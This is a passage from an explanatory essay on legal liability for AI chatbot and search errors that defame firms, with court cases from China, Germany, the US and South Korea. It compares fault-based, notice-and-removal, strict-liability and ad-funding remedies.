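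An apology costs Baidu almost nothing, so the ruling gives AI providers little financial reason to prevent further errors. Baidu apologized only after Li asked the court to enforce the judgment, and it has applied for a retrial. Its chatbot now finds no information when asked about Li, though it answers questions about other lawyers. Li complains that this also keeps the public from finding accurate information about him. Blocking questions about a firm in the same way would stop the chatbot from repeating a false accusation, but it might also keep potential customers from finding the firm.

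Another Chinese court rejected a user's claim over a chatbot that invented a university campus and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) reports that the Hangzhou Internet Court found the provider had taken reasonable care by using common industry measures to improve accuracy and warning users about errors. Liang, in *Hangzhou AI hallucination case*, notes that neither side appealed. A warning is a weaker defense against a firm that never sees the chatbot's answer than against a user, who can check it.

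In September 2026 China's Supreme People's Court issued guidelines for such disputes. Yicai Global's *China's Supreme People's Court Issues First Rules for AI Adjudication* (2026) reports that AI providers can avoid paying compensation if they promptly delete false content after receiving notice. Si Yanli, an official at the court, said that providers cannot review every answer or foresee what users will type. The Munich court thought Google could check its overviews, at least automatically. Both may be right, since a summary with linked sources is easier to check than an open-ended conversation.

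Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) reports that the court's guidelines make users liable if they deliberately induce an AI system to produce harmful falsehoods. People can also ask for an urgent injunction when waiting would cause serious, irreversible harm.

### A tool for writing fake recommendations

The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court has held AI providers liable for what their customers published. Jiang (2026), in *AI firms penalized for fake product review scheme*, describes a writing tool run by two companies. With one click, people who might never have used a product could generate a recommendation for it in the style of a particular social media platform. The platform sued for unfair competition and won 100,000 yuan.

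The court rejected the companies' claim that their service was a neutral tool, because they had designed and advertised it for use on that platform and encouraged people to post about experiences they had never had. This reasoning could apply to software built to mass-produce attacks on carmakers, but it would not apply to a general chatbot that someone misuses.

The award is small, since about 600 to 2,500 membership sales, at 40 to 168 yuan each, would cover it. The money went to the platform for damage to its collection of genuine recommendations. Misled buyers and rival sellers were not part of the case. A firm attacked by such a tool would have to bring its own claim and show its own loss.

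### What a firm would have to prove in the United States

US law protects platforms far more strongly. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. In 1997 a federal appeals court ruled in *Zeran v. America Online* that the protection holds even after the victim tells the service that a post is false. A US platform that carried a fake video like the one about Eastroc would therefore face almost no risk of having to pay the company for defamation.

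Courts have not settled whether Section 230 covers text that a company's own AI wrote. The law withholds protection from anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information. A provider can argue that its AI only rearranges what other websites published, but this is hard to maintain when no website made the claim. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law, have said they don't think it protects generative AI, but their opinion does not bind courts.

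Even without that protection, a firm still has to win an ordinary defamation case. It must show that the statement was false, that someone else received it, and that the provider was at least negligent. If the court considers the firm a public figure, as it may with a famous company, the firm must prove that the provider knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. This standard, called actual malice, is hard to apply to AI because no person wrote the statement. It would be easier to meet if the provider had ignored a complaint about the statement.

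In the best-known decision, *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist in 2023 that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The court found that a reasonable reader would not have taken the answer as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings and the journalist's own doubts. It also found that Walters had not shown negligence or actual malice, and that he had suffered no loss because the journalist soon learned the claim was false and never published it.

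Wolf River has a stronger case on loss, since customers quoted the false text when they canceled. People also read that text in a search result rather than in a chatbot that had warned them repeatedly. But Wolf River must still show that Google was careless, and no US court has decided what careful checking of AI answers requires. Settlements leave that question open. For example, Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* (2026) notes that the activist Robby Starbuck sued over a chatbot's false claim in April 2025 and settled four months later.

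An older case about human error may be a better guide for firms. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet told five subscribers that the building contractor Greenmoss was bankrupt, after a 17-year-old employee confused the firm with one of its former workers. In 1985 the Supreme Court upheld an award of $350,000, most of it punitive, although Greenmoss had not proved actual malice. The court treated the report as a private matter. An AI answer also reaches one reader at a time. But if it falsely says that a state's attorney general is suing a firm, the subject is probably a matter of public concern, which would make such an award harder to get.

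When a falsehood concerns a firm's product rather than its honesty, US law usually requires the firm to prove specific lost sales. A drinks maker like Eastroc would struggle to do that. It also couldn't easily claim the fall in its market value, because its shareholders bear that loss.

### Multiplied damages in South Korea

In December 2025, South Korea's parliament passed a law that lets courts award up to five times the proven loss when news outlets or large online channels spread false information to cause harm or make an unjust profit. For harm that is real but hard to measure, courts can award up to 50 million won (about $34,000). The law is due to take effect in July 2026.

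Economists justify such multipliers by the chance of escaping punishment. If courts hold only a fraction p of offenders liable, damages of m times the loss make the average payment equal the harm when:

m = 1 ÷ p

A multiplier of five is therefore enough if at least one in five offenders pays. But the court has to estimate the loss first, and multiplying the estimate by five also multiplies any error in it. The law also does little about the cases where AI matters most. When an AI system confuses two companies, there is no intent to harm either, and a clickbait writer with thousands of small accounts may not count as a large channel.

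The governing Democratic Party presented the law as a defense against disinformation. Journalists' groups objected that its vague wording would let politicians and business leaders use the threat of huge damages to stop critical reporting. A newspaper that is 90 percent sure of a story about a company may not print it if being wrong could bankrupt the newspaper.

### Four arrangements compared

The cases suggest three liability rules. The fourth arrangement in the table needs no lawsuit.

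| Arrangement | Whose incentive changes | Rumors it reaches | Cost in true speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-based liability | AI providers, which have to make reasonable checks | False AI answers and tools built for fakery | Fairly low if courts define the checks clearly |
| Notice and removal with deadlines | Platforms and AI providers, once someone complains | Posts that spread over days, and AI answers that recur | High if complaining is cheap |
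| Strict liability | Platforms and AI providers, including in how much they publish | Potentially all | Highest, especially for platforms |
| Cutting advertising income | Clickbait makers | Mass-produced clickbait | Low, since posts stay online |

### Paying only for carelessness

Xu Minchuan, a law professor at Southeast University in Nanjing, argues in Legal Daily for fault-based liability. Xu says that AI errors are a known risk, so a provider should pay if it fails to take precautions, even if it could not foresee the particular error. As precautions, two other scholars, Zhang Linghan and Fang Huiying, suggest that providers could apply light checks to lifestyle and entertainment topics but verify claims about crimes against an official database or several independent sources.

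Such a rule would remove little true speech, because a provider could still report a lawsuit that appears in court records. But it might remove early warnings from customers about a fraud that no official source has recorded yet.

The target firm's main difficulty is proving carelessness, because the evidence is inside the provider's systems and a small contractor can rarely afford experts to examine it. Courts may also set the standard of care too low. The Hangzhou Internet Court gave weight to measures that were common in the industry, but a whole industry can be careless. Judge Learned Hand made that point in 1932, when he held tugboat owners liable for not carrying radios, even though few of their competitors carried them.

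### Removing a claim after a complaint

Si defends notice and removal on the grounds that a provider can't check everything but can deal with a specific complaint. The American legal scholar Eugene Volokh similarly argued in *Large Libel Models?* (2023) that an AI company should have to take reasonable steps to block a particular false claim once someone has pointed it out.

A deadline would have helped the German publishers, who waited weeks for a useful reply, but it would do much less to protect share prices. The US Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images posted without consent. Under the same limit, if Eastroc had complained about the video on Tuesday morning, the platforms could have left it online until Thursday, halfway through the four-day fall in its share price. The limit would have made no difference to a fall as fast as Emulex's.

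The larger cost is that platforms have little reason to defend true posts. Suppose a video earns a platform 50 yuan, and losing a lawsuit over it would cost 10,000 yuan. The platform saves money by deleting the video after a complaint whenever the chance that it is false exceeds:

50 ÷ 10,000 = 0.5%

A company could therefore get an accurate video about faulty brakes removed just by complaining. These figures are invented, but weak complaints are common in copyright law, which has used this system for decades. Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield found in 2016 that nearly 30 percent of the automated removal requests they examined were of questionable validity. Penalizing false complaints would help, as would letting the person who posted the video reply before it is removed.

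Deleting one sentence from an AI answer does not stop the system from writing another like it. Li Xiaoliang says that false suggestions kept returning after Baidu told him it had dealt with them. A provider that has to block every version of a claim may find it simplest to block the subject's name.

### Paying for every false statement

The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that strict liability, unlike a fault rule, gives a provider reason to consider whether to offer a service at all. Under a fault rule, a careful provider pays nothing for the errors that remain after its checks, while under strict liability it pays for those too. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has argued for strict liability for some AI harms, mainly out of concern about catastrophes. Strict liability would also spare firms harmed by false answers from having to prove what went wrong inside the AI system.

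A strictly liable provider would pay for all the harm from its errors but receive only part of the benefit from its correct answers. Suppose it earns 1 cent from each answer about whether a company is trustworthy, and its remaining errors cost firms an average of 3 cents per answer. The provider would stop answering. If correct warnings about real frauds were worth 10 cents per answer to users, users would lose more than firms gained.

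Chen Kun, a law professor at Nanjing University, praises the Baidu ruling for avoiding a burden that might crush innovation. Google made a similar argument in Munich, but the court found that the company had offered no evidence that liability would make AI search impossible. Still, the risk from liability is not trivial. *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results* cites an analysis that found inaccuracies in about 10 percent of AI Overviews, though most of those presumably harm no firm.

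The case for strict liability is weakest for platforms, which would have to pay for posts they had no way of knowing were false. The European Union has extended strict product liability to software, effective December 9, 2026, but only for harm to individuals, such as injury, damaged property or lost data. A firm that loses customers because of a false AI answer can't claim compensation under these rules.

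### Cutting off the money

The commentator Wang Fan wants platforms to stop paying people who spread rumors, and the Shanghai campaign against carmakers shows that a small change might be enough. If platforms had withheld each account's first 20 yuan, about what the average account in the campaign earned, until the account had passed an identity check and gone a few weeks without serious complaints, the pair behind the campaign would have lost most of their income. Honest new writers would have waited longer for a small payment, but their articles would have stayed online.

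There is some evidence that money affects how false stories spread. Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker found that sharing of false stories about vaccines on Facebook fell by 75 percent compared with Twitter after Facebook banned fake news sites from buying advertisements. The ban limited paid promotion rather than income, so this evidence is only indirect.

Advertisers often don't know which websites their ads fund. Wajeeha Ahmad, Ananya Sen and colleagues reported in Nature in 2024 that companies using automated advertising systems were about ten times as likely as others to have their ads appear on misinformation websites, so a carmaker could in principle help fund false stories about itself.

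Critics worry about who decides what counts as misinformation. In June 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission let two large advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic, merge on the condition that they not agree with others to withhold advertising from publishers because of the publishers' political views. A rule based on how accounts behave, such as thousands of new accounts posting before dawn, avoids most of this problem because nobody has to judge the content. A small news site that loses its advertising by mistake could still close before anyone corrects the error.

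Cutting payments would not deter people who make their money by trading, as Sun did. It also would not affect a search company's false answer about a solar contractor, because nobody wrote that answer for money.
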